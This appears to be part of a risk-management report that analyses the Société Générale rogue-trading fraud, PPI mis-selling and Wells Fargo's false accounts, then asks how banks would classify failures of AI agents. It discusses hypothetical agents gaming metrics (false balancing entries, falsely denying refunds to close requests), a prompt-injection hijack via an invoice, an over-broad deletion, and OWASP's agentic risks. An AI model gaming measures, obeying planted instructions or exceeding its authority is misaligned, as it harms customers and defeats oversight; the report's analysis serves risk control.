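Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 in the middle office, whose staff record and check trades, and later became a junior trader. His job was to quote prices for turbo warrants, which are bets on a price that end early if the price crosses a set level. He was also supposed to offset the risk these warrants created and, from July 2007, profit from competitors' mispriced ones. His desk had a limit of €125 million on its net position, the difference between its purchases and sales.

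Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised positions began in 2005 and stayed below about €140 million until the end of 2006. In 2007 he bet that share indices would fall, and by July the position exceeded €30 billion. He closed it in August, built another of €30 billion by the end of October and closed that too. These trades made about €1.5 billion, which he hid. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he bet €49 billion that the indices would rise, when the bank's own capital was about €31 billion. The bank discovered the position on 20 January, sold it over the next three days in a falling market and lost €6.4 billion. Subtracting the hidden profit gives the final loss of €4.9 billion.

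He hid such sums by entering invented trades that offset the real ones. If he bought index futures worth €1 billion, for example, he could enter an invented sale of the same amount. The bank's software would then calculate a net position of zero and show the desk within its limit, but the bank would still own the futures and bear any loss. The inspectors found 947 invented trades of this kind.

A bank normally discovers an invented trade when it asks the other party to confirm it. Kerviel avoided this by inventing trades with a distant start date, which nobody confirmed until a few days beforehand, or trades with a subsidiary, which the bank reconciled only once a month. Sometimes he listed the other party as "pending". He cancelled each trade before the check and entered a new one.

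He also had to hide the profits, which would have pointed to the positions, so he recorded 115 pairs of invented trades at unrealistic prices. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53, creating a false loss of €22.7 million. He also used at least nine false accounting corrections, called provisions, which staff checked only at the end of the month. Genuine provisions rarely exceeded €1 million, but his largest false one was for almost €1.5 billion.

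The inspectors found no sign that he used anyone else's login without the owner's knowledge. A trading assistant entered almost 15 per cent of the invented trades. The inspectors suspected collusion but could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts.

The investigators found no sign that Kerviel stole money. He declared earnings of €43 million for 2007, six times the previous year's, so he could hope for a larger bonus. About €25 million of these earnings supposedly came from trading on the bank's own account, but his authorised trades of that kind explain only about €3 million.

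### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors defined an alert as any e-mail exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 alerts from June 2006 to January 2008. Of these, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked and 10 had no established link.

| What staff were checking | Department | Alerts | Direct link | Why the alert went no further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
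| Whether traders' and back-office records match | Operations | 10 | 9 | The procedure did not require staff to test his explanations or tell a superior |
| Whether trading results match the accounts | Operations and finance | 13 | 12 | Staff accepted unlikely corrections, and managers did not react |
| Whether trades are entered correctly | Operations | 6 | 3 | Same as for mismatched records |
| Whether trades settle and match outside records | Operations | 4 | 4 | Staff concentrated on clearing the mismatch |
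| Whether trades between group companies match | Finance | 5 | 5 | Finance accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Whether trading data explain the account balances | Finance | 7 | 0 | The check asked nothing more |
| Whether positions are within market risk limits | Risk | 25 | 2 | Staff blamed recording problems and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Whether exposure to one counterparty is too high | Risk and trading support | 2 | 2 | Trading support did not try to understand his explanation |
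| Whether brokers' fees match their invoices | Operations | 1 | 1 | The check covered only the invoices |
| How much capital the trades require | Finance | 1 | 1 | This alert exposed the fraud |

The market risk team received the most alerts, but only two of its alerts were directly linked to the fraud, presumably because the invented trades cancelled out the apparent market risk. Operations and finance received 35 of the 39 directly linked alerts. Their staff were comparing records and noticed some very odd trades, including one due to mature on a Saturday and one for €7 billion with no real counterparty. Kerviel himself caused the alert about brokers' fees by asking why his were so high.

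In a review for the bank's directors, the accounting firm PwC (2008) found that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation for it was true. Cancelling a trade removes the discrepancy whether the trade was a typing error or a fraud, so Kerviel could satisfy most of these checks by cancelling. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had failed to follow a procedure that might have revealed the fraud.

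A warning also came from outside the bank in November 2007, when the derivatives exchange Eurex asked about Kerviel's strategy and mentioned a purchase of 6,000 futures contracts in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. The compliance department passed his answers on to Eurex. His managers also knew he avoided taking holidays, and accepted his reasons.

Nobody at the time had the table that makes the 74 e-mail exchanges look damning, so it is easy to judge the staff too harshly. The inspectors also don't say how many alerts other traders caused, so we can't tell how much Kerviel's would have stood out.

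### The alert that worked

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had eight invented trades on the books with the subsidiary. In the first days of January he changed the counterparty to an outside broker. On 7 January the risk department's daily report showed an enormous exposure to that broker, and staff suspected a data error. An employee in trading support asked Kerviel about it and later admitted to not understanding his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the alert disappeared the next day, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

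But the finance department had received a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate how much capital the bank needed. On 15 January its staff found the same eight trades in their results. Kerviel gave several explanations over the next few days. On 17 January he said that the real counterparty was a different bank, and the next day he produced a forged confirmation. At a meeting that evening, a manager suggested calling the other bank. The call, on Saturday 19 January, revealed that the trade did not exist.

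The capital calculation exposed the fraud although it was not designed to. This was partly because finance was working from an earlier copy of the data, so the trader could not make the problem go away by cancelling the trades. People from several departments then compared what he had told them, and someone finally asked the supposed other party about the trades.

### Category, ownership and follow-up

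The bank had a category for Kerviel's conduct, but the way it ranked risks still mattered. In July 2008 the Commission bancaire, then France's banking supervisor, fined the bank €4 million. Its decision, in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), describes procedures designed for market risk that suited operational risk badly. The bank's auditors had already recommended stricter checks on confirmations and cancelled trades, but the bank was slow to act because it underestimated the operational risk of activities that carried less market risk. Similarly, its limit on net positions measured market risk reasonably well, but with no limit on gross positions, two huge trades in opposite directions looked harmless.

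A firm could make the same mistake with AI agents if it ranked them by their exposure to attackers, as Rozen's score partly does.

Fragmented ownership explains more of the failure. The Commission bancaire found that the control teams were organised by product and had no way to notice that one trader was behind many anomalies. Supervision on the desk was also weak. Kerviel's manager left in January 2007 and was not replaced until April, and in March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account. By the end of March his hidden futures position had reached about €5.5 billion. The bank later planned to combine tasks from seven services in one group with an overview of trading.

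De Vauplane, Daigre and other French lawyers and bankers thought the supervisor had been a little unfair. In *Chronique droit financier et boursier* (2008), they point out that investment banks commonly organise their controls by product and that faults are easier to see afterwards. They also warn that more procedures could just produce manuals of doubtful use. But they accept that the bank had been slow to correct known weaknesses, and note that Kerviel's trades were so simple that they escaped limits designed for complicated ones.

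The bank's rules for recording losses would not have helped much. In July 2005 Kerviel's manager noticed an unauthorised position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz and reprimanded him informally. If the bank had discovered all the unauthorised trading on 31 December 2007, it would have had a profit of €1.5 billion, which a database that excludes gains would not record.

To tighten access, the bank introduced regular password changes and tested biometric identification, although PwC found that some staff had left their biometric cards in open areas. Even a perfect system would only have confirmed Kerviel's identity. The bank also removed traders' ability to change data in middle-office software, which was more relevant because he had used such access to enter false provisions. Under the FSB's broad definition, his false records could count as a cyber incident because they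 damaged the integrity of data, but that classification might well have led the bank to spend even more on passwords.

### Whether the managers knew

Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they deny. If he is right, the bank did not overlook the risk. According to a report quoted by the French news site Mediapart, it is doubtful that his direct superior could have missed the growing number of alerts in 2007.

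The bank's own findings give this some support. Kerviel's manager tolerated unauthorised bets opened and closed within a day, and the two exchanged e-mails about them from November 2004. PwC describes a desk that regularly exceeded its limits and where traders moved results between themselves. Nobody examined Kerviel's rising profits closely. The seven forged e-mails don't settle the question, since he sent most of them to control and support staff. But tolerating small bets is very different from approving one of €49 billion, and the inspectors concluded that his superiors knew neither the size of the hidden positions nor how he concealed them.

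The courts accepted that the bank did not know about the trading, but also blamed it heavily. The Cour d'appel de Paris's *Arrêt rendu le 24 octobre 2012* upheld Kerviel's 2010 conviction for breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system. It also upheld his sentence of five years in prison, two of them suspended, and the order to repay the full €4.9 billion. In 2014 France's highest court confirmed the conviction but cancelled the damages because the appeal judges had not taken the bank's own faults into account (Le Club des juristes, 2016).

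In September 2016 a court in Versailles reduced the damages to €1 million. The judges said the loss could not have happened without the bank's "woefully inadequate" controls (translated in Business Recorder, 2016). They also described the failings as managerial choices that favoured taking risks for profit. This is close to Kerviel's version, but managers can choose weak controls without knowing what a particular trader is doing.

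An employment tribunal ruled in June 2016 that Jérôme Kerviel's dismissal was unjustified, but an appeal court reversed this in 2018. The Cour de cassation (2021) upheld the reversal. It held that his criminal conviction depended on the finding that the bank did not know about his activities, so the employment judges had to accept that finding. It did not reweigh the evidence about his superiors.

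### How an AI agent would differ

An AI agent with a valid account could get past many of the same checks. Suppose the invented bank's payments agent adds false entries to make the accounts agree, then removes them before the monthly check. Access controls would show only permitted actions by a permitted user. If staff asked the agent to explain a mismatch and accepted its answer, they would repeat the mistake Société Générale's staff made with Kerviel.

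An AI agent's motive would differ from Kerviel's. The courts found that he acted for personal and professional gain, with no proven wish to harm the bank. An agent has no bonus or career, but if the bank scores it on how often the accounts agree, it might learn to enter false balancing items. Fear of prison wouldn't deter it. Compulsory holidays give a colleague a chance to look at a trader's books, and the bank could check an agent in a similar way by regularly handing its work to a different system.

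Kerviel and his assistant entered about a thousand invented trades over three years, and the inspectors thought managing them was probably a major workload. Software could enter that many in minutes, so a monthly check would be even less useful, although the bank could also automate its checks.

AI agents also differ from human traders in that they can be copied. After the fraud, the inspectors examined 315 other people in the bank's trading businesses and found nobody using Kerviel's methods. If the bank ran 300 copies of one agent, a fault in one would probably be present in many, and each copy's errors might be too small to trigger an alert. But the bank could also test a copy repeatedly on invented transactions before giving it real ones.

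Logs of an AI agent's actions could give investigators a fuller record than they had of Kerviel's actions, but someone has to check them. The inspectors identified his seven forged e-mails partly by searching the bank's archive for the originals and finding none. The bank could have done the same for the first five in 2007, when control staff received them.

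## Mis-sold insurance in Britain and false accounts at Wells Fargo

The loss at Société Générale came from one trader who worked hard to hide it. Two other scandals, over payment protection insurance (PPI) in Britain and false accounts at the American bank Wells Fargo, involved thousands of branch staff whose managers watched their sales closely. The Basel table had categories for both. Unsuitable sales come under "clients, products and business practices", and an employee who opens an account without the customer's knowledge may also have committed "internal fraud". If banks overlook misconduct mainly because they have no category for it, they should have noticed these cases early.

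### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers the repayments on a loan or credit card if the borrower falls ill, has an accident or loses a job. It suits some borrowers, but British banks also sold it to people who could never claim or did not know they had bought it. For example, if a self-employed plumber borrowed £5,000 and a clerk added a £1,000 policy against redundancy, the cover would be worthless because the plumber has no employer. The clerk would still have made a sale, and the bank would have earned money from the premium.

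In *Risky business*, a report for the campaign group Consumers International, Lindley (2014) blames much of the mis-selling on how banks paid and managed their staff. A typical scheme gave points for each product, based partly on how profitable it was, and set a target for every branch and employee. At one British bank, staff got the same reward for opening one account with a monthly fee as for opening 25 basic accounts. Staff who missed their targets could be disciplined. The consumer organisation Which? found that a sales culture could survive after a bank removed the bonuses.

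An early warning came in 2005, when the charity Citizens Advice made a formal complaint about PPI to the Office of Fair Trading. The banks later went to court over the regulator's rules for handling complaints, and lost in April 2011. Their provisions for misconduct, the money they set aside for expected costs, rose from that year and peaked in 2013.

A loss database has nothing to record in the meantime. The plumber's policy appears in the accounts as income in the year of the sale. If the plumber complains and the bank rejects the complaint, there is still no loss to record. The bank records a loss only when it sets money aside or pays, and a £1,000 refund is far below the minimum for ORX's shared data unless the bank groups it with other refunds.

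The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British firms treat customers and markets, underestimated how many complaints and how much redress were still to come. In August 2014, its *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* counted over 13 million complaints and £16 billion in redress so far, and said the FCA believed the affair was entering its final stages. By April 2020, the FCA counted over 32.4 million complaints and £38 billion. Part of the increase followed its own campaign to publicise the deadline for complaining, so the number of complaints depended on how many customers knew they could complain, as well as on how many policies the banks had mis-sold. But most of the complaints had merit. The FCA's *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* says firms upheld nearly 75 per cent of those they assessed for mis-selling.

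Banks also hold capital against operational losses that have not happened yet, which should have helped. Lindley found that PPI provisions exceeded all the capital for operational risk at four of the major British banking groups, and were more than five times as large at Lloyds. The comparison is a little unfair to the banks, because the provisions built up over several years and the capital is meant to cover one very bad year. The Co-operative Bank has less of an excuse, because it reduced its capital for operational risk from £128.6 million in 2009 to £115.3 million in 2012. In 2013 it found that its total capital was £1.5 billion too low, and almost half of that shortfall came from mis-selling and similar problems.

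The methods for calculating this capital relied on past data. The simpler ones took a percentage of a bank's recent income, and one of them applied its lowest rate, 12 per cent, to retail banking. Larger banks could use their own models, but these might rate a bank as low-risk because its past losses were low. A bank that had mis-sold insurance for years without paying any redress could look very safe.

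### The rise of conduct risk

The event type "clients, products and business practices" already made up about half the value of the larger losses in the 2008 survey, and its share rose further in the surge after the financial crisis. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, losses peaked in 2009 when counted by the date banks discovered them, but in 2011 when counted by the date they entered the accounts. The rise came from much larger losses, since the number of events did not surge in the same way. Most of the ten largest operational losses of 2011 fell under clients, products and business practices, according to the trade publication Risk.net's *Top ten operational risk events for financial services companies in 2011*.

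Losses of this type also take the longest to reach a bank's accounts:

| Event type | Average days from event to discovery | Average days from event to accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 566 | 827 |
| Employment practices | 165 | 613 |
| Internal fraud | 299 | 448 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | 254 | 397 |
| External fraud | 117 | 199 |
| Technology and infrastructure failures | 77 | 139 |

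A manager who relies on booked losses therefore learns of a computer failure within about five months, but doesn't learn of bad sales practices for more than two years. The delay was much longer for many PPI policies.

Supervisors responded by treating misconduct as a separate subject. Britain split its financial regulator in 2013 and made the FCA responsible for conduct. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published its *Report on misconduct risk in the banking sector* in 2015. The report explains that conduct risk has two meanings. For supervisors concerned with a bank's solvency, it is part of operational risk and mostly falls under the categories "clients, products and business practices" or "internal fraud". For supervisors of conduct, it also includes harm to customers. The plumber's worthless policy is a conduct problem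 on the day of the sale, but it becomes an operational loss only when the bank has to pay.

The ESRB concluded that banks had often set aside too little money for misconduct, and too late. It noted that the simpler capital formulas dated from the early 2000s, when misconduct costs were smaller and supervisors knew little about operational risk. By then supervisors had begun to include misconduct in stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis. In 2014 they did this in three ways:

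- The Federal Reserve used models based mainly on past losses. These produced $130 billion to $150 billion of operational losses over nine quarters, but past cases were a poor guide because fines had grown so much.
- The Bank of England asked banks for their own estimates of future misconduct costs, then made separate estimates case by case and challenged figures that looked too low.
- The European Banking Authority also asked banks for estimates, but it specified no method and supervisors did not challenge the results.

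All three approaches were ways to estimate the future cost of misconduct, which a database of booked losses cannot show. The Bank of England's approach was probably the most useful as a warning because someone outside the bank being assessed checked the figures, although outsiders could not see how the Bank of England had reached its own.

A new heading could still leave people uninformed. The FCA's consumer panel pointed out in *Reducing conduct of business risks in EU banking* (2015) that banks were listing provisions of hundreds of millions of pounds as "other" redress, with little detail about what the provisions covered.

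Operational losses have since fallen. ORX's *Gross op risk losses fall despite geopolitical and regulatory uncertainty* reports that its member banks lost €13.8 billion in one year, compared with an annual average of €23.8 billion over the previous five. Most of the decrease came from fewer problems with conduct and transactions. ORX suggests that digital processes may be responsible, and the largest cases from the crisis had also ended, so the decrease is not clear evidence that attention to conduct risk reduced losses. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) reports the lowest losses in five years. Losses usually appear in the accounts after a delay, so some of the misconduct of those years is probably not included yet.

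### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The fullest account of the American case is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the investigation, for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. One of the four chaired the board's risk committee, whose work was under review. Bloxham (2017) argues in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the directors largely ignored the board's part in the scandal. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, declined to be interviewed, so the report's account of her motives comes from other people and e-mails.

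Wells Fargo wanted each customer to hold as many of its products as possible, a strategy called cross-selling. The retail bank raised its sales targets almost every year. Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to reach them. Daily reports ranked managers against one another, and in some areas senior managers phoned branches several times a day to ask about sales. In early 2012, a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one with 13 could earn $800. Missing the target could lead to a poor review and sometimes dismissal.

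Some Wells Fargo staff met their targets by opening accounts and ordering cards without asking the customer. Others sold duplicate accounts that customers did not need, or signed up their relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18, a husband with 21, a brother with 14 and a father with four.

The bank did measure the quality of sales, by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers had paid more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if the rate fell too low, and at one point a banker received credit for a new account only if it held $100. Some employees then moved a customer's money from an existing account into the new one, or briefly deposited their own. The bank called this simulated funding. PwC later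 identified 1,534,280 accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that might have involved it. PwC was counting suspicious patterns, so some of those customers may have moved the money themselves. The count also covers only checking and savings accounts, not the credit cards that staff may have ordered without permission.

The bank also phoned customers to ask about the service. Some staff entered false phone numbers so that nobody could reach an unhappy customer. At one branch, at least 192 numbers were deleted as a result.

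Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for violations of its sales rules. In September 2016, regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney announced settlements with the bank. The penalties totalled $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017). The board took back or withheld a similar amount of senior managers' pay.

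### What each department called the problem

Many people outside the retail bank knew about the dismissals. They described them in different ways, and each description gave them a reason to leave the sales targets alone:

| Department | How its staff saw the problem | What they looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Employees "gaming" the bonus scheme | The cost of lawsuits by dismissed staff, which was under $1 million over a year and a half |
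| Human resources | Separate cases of misconduct | Individual dismissals, which nobody combined into an overall picture |
| Audit | A risk that the bank's controls were managing | Whether the bank detected and dismissed offenders |
| Central risk department | A small, well-contained problem for the retail bank to manage | About 1,000 dismissals a year, which the chief operational risk officer considered low and stable |
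| Retail bank's leaders | "Slippage", or a mismatch between product and customer | Whether unwanted accounts stayed within an acceptable limit |

In December 2013 the auditors rated the detection of sales violations as effective because the bank was finding offenders and dismissing them. This reasoning was circular, since more dismissals could make the controls look better. The auditors also checked on paper whether the bonus schemes encouraged misconduct and judged them adequately balanced, but did not interview any bankers about how the schemes worked in practice.

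The chief executive, John Stumpf, reasoned in much the same way. When he learned in 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of the retail workforce each year for sales violations, he took this as evidence that 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. The retail bank's head of strategic planning found it "mind boggling" that the figure was "so low". But it covered only the people the bank had caught, and the total grew each year as different people were dismissed.

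An insurance rule also encouraged the bank to see each case as a matter of personal dishonesty. American banks must insure against dishonest acts by their employees, and the insurance does not cover anyone already known to have committed certain dishonest acts. Wells Fargo therefore normally had to dismiss such people, whatever had led them to do it. In 2002, when nearly a whole branch in Colorado had gamed a sales campaign, the bank persuaded its insurer to make an exception so that it could keep some of the employees. A senior executive who had dealt with that case later saw new reports the same way, as young employees cheating on their bonuses without affecting customers.

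Until 2015, most of these people believed that customers had suffered no harm. They counted fees and penalties as harm, but not the misuse of customers' names and personal information. On that narrow definition they were not far wrong. The directors' consultants found that customers paid no fees on the vast majority of accounts that had never received any money, and that only 1.7 per cent of these accounts incurred a charge that the bank did not reverse. A database of booked losses would have contained very little about the false accounts until the bank itself paid penalties.

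Some people at the bank saw the cause despite the labels. In August 2004, a manager in its internal investigations group wrote a report entitled "Gaming". The manager projected 680 cases that year, up from 63 in 2000. According to the report, staff felt they had to cheat to meet their goals and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended reducing or abolishing the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people after changing their schemes. The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel managers all received a copy. The Wells Fargo directors found no evidence that it went any higher. The bank kept its sales goals for another 12 years.

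### What the board heard

Before 2014, the board's audit committee saw sales violations reported only as one of many kinds of employee misconduct, such as embezzlement and expense fraud. In the section on suspicious activity, sales violations came under "false statement", one of 21 categories in 2009. The full board also received a quarterly list of the company's largest risks, usually 20 to 40, that did not include sales practices.

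That changed after the *Los Angeles Times* published articles about the sales culture in October and December 2013. In February 2014 the board and its risk committee first received reports that identified sales practices as a major risk, and the committee's report rated the risk as high. This had surprisingly little effect. The bank's new risk framework of July 2014 listed sales practices as a type of risk for the central risk department to oversee, but nobody in the department was responsible for it until 2015. In February 2015 managers lowered the rating to medium because they thought the retail bank was making progress. They raised it again in May, after the Los Angeles city attorney sued.

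Later that month, the risk committee asked how many people the bank had dismissed across its retail business. It heard about 230, all from one investigation. The internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation had included the 1 per cent figure, but it was removed during a conference call that nobody says they remember. The directors think the retail bank's risk officer, supported by Tolstedt, probably argued that the number was unreliable. The board learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements in September 2016.

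In the summer of 2013, Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, encouraged Tolstedt to consult European banks about conduct risk, because regulators were examining sales practices in Britain. Tolstedt and some colleagues travelled to London and Stockholm that August. The retail bank lowered its sales goals a little for 2014 but kept them until 2016.

### A comparison with reward hacking

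The false accounts resemble reward hacking, because staff met the bank's measures while defeating their purpose. The bank wanted customers to use more of its services, but it counted new accounts, so staff opened accounts that nobody used. When it then counted funded accounts, staff moved money around, and when it surveyed customers, staff changed the customers' telephone numbers. Each new check became another target once the bank attached rewards or penalties to it. The same could happen if the invented bank began to judge its payments agent by customers' ratings as well as by the number of queries the agent closes.

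The comparison fails in some ways. The employees generally knew they were breaking the rules, and most of those dismissed admitted it. An AI system can exploit a badly chosen measure without fearing dismissal, and perhaps without representing its behaviour as cheating. Many staff also objected. They called the bank's ethics line, wrote to Stumpf and commented on an online petition, while several regional managers argued against the targets for years. An organisation that replaced them with software would lose those warnings unless it found another way to get them. But it could change the measure of success and retest the software within days, without overcoming anyone's loyalty to the old sales model.

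It is also unclear how far the bank's leaders wanted something different from what they measured. Nobody senior seems to have wanted unauthorised accounts. But the head of strategic planning reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one, and another manager worried that strict enforcement would make staff too cautious to sell. To that extent, managers had accepted the unwanted accounts as a side effect of selling. The comparison is weaker still for PPI, because the banks had asked their staff to sell the policies, and they did profit until customers claimed the money back.

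### Incentives, labels and measures

Incentives better explain why staff misbehaved. At Wells Fargo, allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, as sales goals became harder to reach. They fell to 958 by early 2016, after the bank had eased the goals. Regions with the most aggressive managers tended to have the most suspicious accounts. Dismissed employees mostly blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. They had a reason to blame someone else, and lawyers did not randomly select the 1,341 files they reviewed, but the 2004 report had described the same fear of dismissal.

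The later improvement is harder to interpret. The bank eased its goals at about the same time as it improved training and monitoring and came under press scrutiny. It also paused some monitoring in late 2013 and early 2014, which may have reduced how many cases it found. But the improvement was probably real, because the funding rate rose above 95 per cent by 2016 and the number of accounts with signs of simulated funding fell steadily from late 2013.

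Labels help more to explain why other departments did so little. A lawyer who calls something gaming will ask what the lawsuits cost, and an auditor who sees a detection process will ask whether it detects anyone. But the labels came partly from the same incentives. The retail bank's leaders had built their success on cross-selling, and they preferred words such as "slippage" that made the problem sound normal. When Loughlin's department asked in 2012 about the quality of sales, the retail bank's leaders answered with a presentation full of jargon. Tolstedt told a regional manager to stop talking to Loughlin. A better category would have given Loughlin a stronger reason to insist, but he had no authority to change the targets.

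Neither explanation fully accounts for the late alarm. Banks had for years used a category that fitted both PPI and the false accounts, but they usually measured it by the money already lost. For PPI, that figure stayed low while the banks were selling the policies and rose only when they had to refund customers. At Wells Fargo, it would have stayed low almost until the settlements. The measure was therefore useful for totalling losses afterwards, but not for early warning. Wells Fargo's main measure of success, a cross-selling figure of about six products per household, would not have revealed the problem either, since removing all the suspicious accounts and cards would have lowered it by no more than 0.04.

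A forward-looking measure would have needed to count something that changes before the money is lost, such as complaints, unused accounts or staff turnover. Wells Fargo had several such measures. Its funding rate was falling for years before the newspaper articles, and in 2012 the internal investigators told several senior managers about a worrying rise in sales cases. But the retail bank used the funding rate as a minimum standard for sales. In Arizona, the regional manager told a subordinate to stay above 87.5 per cent and warned that aiming for 100 would reduce sales. Few people treated the unfunded accounts as a sign that customers might not have agreed to them.

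One manager offered an innocent explanation, comparing unused accounts to bread makers that people buy with good intentions and leave in the cupboard. That was surely true of some accounts, but the funding rate alone could not show how many. The bank could have estimated the number by phoning a random sample of customers with empty accounts, provided someone outside the branch had first checked their phone numbers.

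## What security frameworks record about AI agents

Each department at Wells Fargo described the false accounts in the terms of its own work. A bank that makes its security department responsible for AI agents will likewise get descriptions of their failures in security terms, such as incident, attack and vulnerability. These terms cover more than hacking, but their scope depends on which definition or list the department uses.

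### Who puts AI agents under cyber risk

Published advice on where to put AI agents varies. Rozen would let either the security chief or the head of AI governance own the register. Kroll, a cyber and risk consultancy, divides the risk from agents into operational, cyber, model, regulatory and reputational risk. It treats errors that pass from one agent to the next as operational risk, and forgotten agents with working passwords as cyber risk. But it expects the chief information security officer to explain all five to the board. It also wants a named person to be accountable for what each agent does.

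*The Infinite Surface* (Yee-Sobraques, 2026), an article for risk managers, comes closer to a pure cyber view. It argues that AI is part of every other risk and shouldn't have its own category. All five of its cases involve people who meant to deceive or steal, such as the fraudsters who used a fake video call to get $25 million from a company in Hong Kong. Yee-Sobraques regards hallucinations and "emergent behavior" as operational problems that the industry will eventually solve through standards. The article also criticises the World Economic Forum for listing harm from AI separately from cyber insecurity in its 2026 risk report.

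The cyber view has both supporters and critics, but neither Kroll nor Yee-Sobraques counts how many companies follow it. Kroll reports that 94 per cent of organisations see cybersecurity as a primary business risk, but that figure doesn't show how they classify AI agents.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how financial firms manage information and communication technology (ICT). It defines an ICT asset as any software or hardware in the systems a firm uses, which includes an AI agent. Every EU bank that uses AI agents must therefore cover them in its ICT risk framework and make a control function responsible for overseeing that risk. The bank may also list them under conduct risk or model risk, but DORA doesn't require this.

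### Three definitions applied to three events

The FSB's lexicon defines a cyber incident broadly, as any event that "adversely affects the cyber security" of an information system or its information.

The US standards institute NIST has several definitions of an incident in its glossary. Under the one in *Computer Security Incident*, taken from NIST's guide to incident response, an event is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority". It is also an incident if it breaks, or is about to break, the law or the organisation's policies on security and acceptable use.

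Article 3 of DORA defines an ICT-related incident as a single event or series of linked events, "unplanned by the financial entity", that both compromises the security of its network and information systems and harms its data or services.

None of the three definitions requires an attacker. DORA and the lexicon both have a separate, narrower term, "cyber attack", for malicious acts.

Suppose three things go wrong at the invented bank:

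- **Hijacking.** A fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the payments agent obeys it and changes a supplier's bank details.
- **Deletion.** A clerk asks an agent to remove duplicate suppliers, and it deletes one that the bank still uses.
- **Misleading customers.** The bank judges a customer service agent by how many refund requests it closes. The agent tells customers that they have no right to a refund, although they do. It only reads accounts and sends messages, both of which the bank allows.

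| Event | FSB lexicon | NIST | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Misleading customers | Only on a very generous reading | Only if it breaks the law or a relevant policy | Probably not |

The deletion clearly meets the lexicon's definition because the list of suppliers is no longer complete. It also seems to meet NIST's definition because the clerk authorised the agent to delete only duplicates, although someone could object that the agent had authority to delete. DORA also requires that an incident compromise the security of the bank's systems. One missing record may not do that, but damage to data is close to the core of what the law covers.

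The misleading messages are much harder to classify as a cyber incident, because the customers' accounts are correct, the system is running and no data has leaked. The agent lacks reliability, which the FSB lexicon defines as "consistent intended behaviour and results", but reliability is only an optional part of the lexicon's definition of cyber security. If a false message counted as a loss of integrity because its information is inaccurate, then an employee who e-mailed a customer the wrong interest rate would also have caused a cyber incident, and few security teams would accept that.

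That case doesn't meet DORA's first condition, because the agent gives customers a worse service but the systems remain secure. BaFin's *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025), a short explanation from the German financial supervisor, repeats that an incident must meet both conditions. By contrast, a "payment-related incident" needs only to harm a firm's payment data or payment services, and it need not involve ICT. If an agent paid customers' bills twice, the bank could probably report that without finding a security failure.

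NIST's definition of an incident is the most promising because its second half covers violations of law and policy. Refusing refunds that customers are owed may well be illegal, and read literally, the definition includes any violation of law, though it was presumably written with computer security in mind. Another version in the same glossary omits the word "law". The reference to policies is more useful in practice. If the bank's acceptable-use policy forbids agents to give customers false information, the messages violate the policy and count as an incident. The bank could add that rule without creating a new category or department.

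The same change wouldn't help a bank that uses the lexicon. Its 2018 edition included violations of security and acceptable-use policies, but the FSB removed them in 2023. It also removed events that only jeopardised security, to draw a clear line at the point where harm occurs. Suppose an agent is about to delete the entire supplier list and an employee stops it. NIST's definition covers that near miss, but the FSB's and DORA's do not. A bank that counts only FSB incidents would therefore miss it, as would a bank that counts only booked losses.

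### What the security lists contain

A definition determines whether an event counts, while a list of risks gives staff specific things to look for. One of the best-known lists for agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes guidance on software security. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce its ten entries. The last column below is a judgement based on their short descriptions:

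| Entry | What goes wrong | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions make an assistant leak data | Yes |
| Tool misuse | An agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Not always |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope | Usually |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons components that the agent loads | Yes |
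| Unexpected code execution | Plain-language instructions open a way to run code remotely | Usually |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes an agent's behaviour long afterwards | Yes |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Fake messages misdirect groups of agents | Yes |
| Cascading failures | False signals spread through automated systems | No |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Confident explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | No |
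| Rogue agents | An agent is misaligned, conceals things or acts on its own initiative | No |

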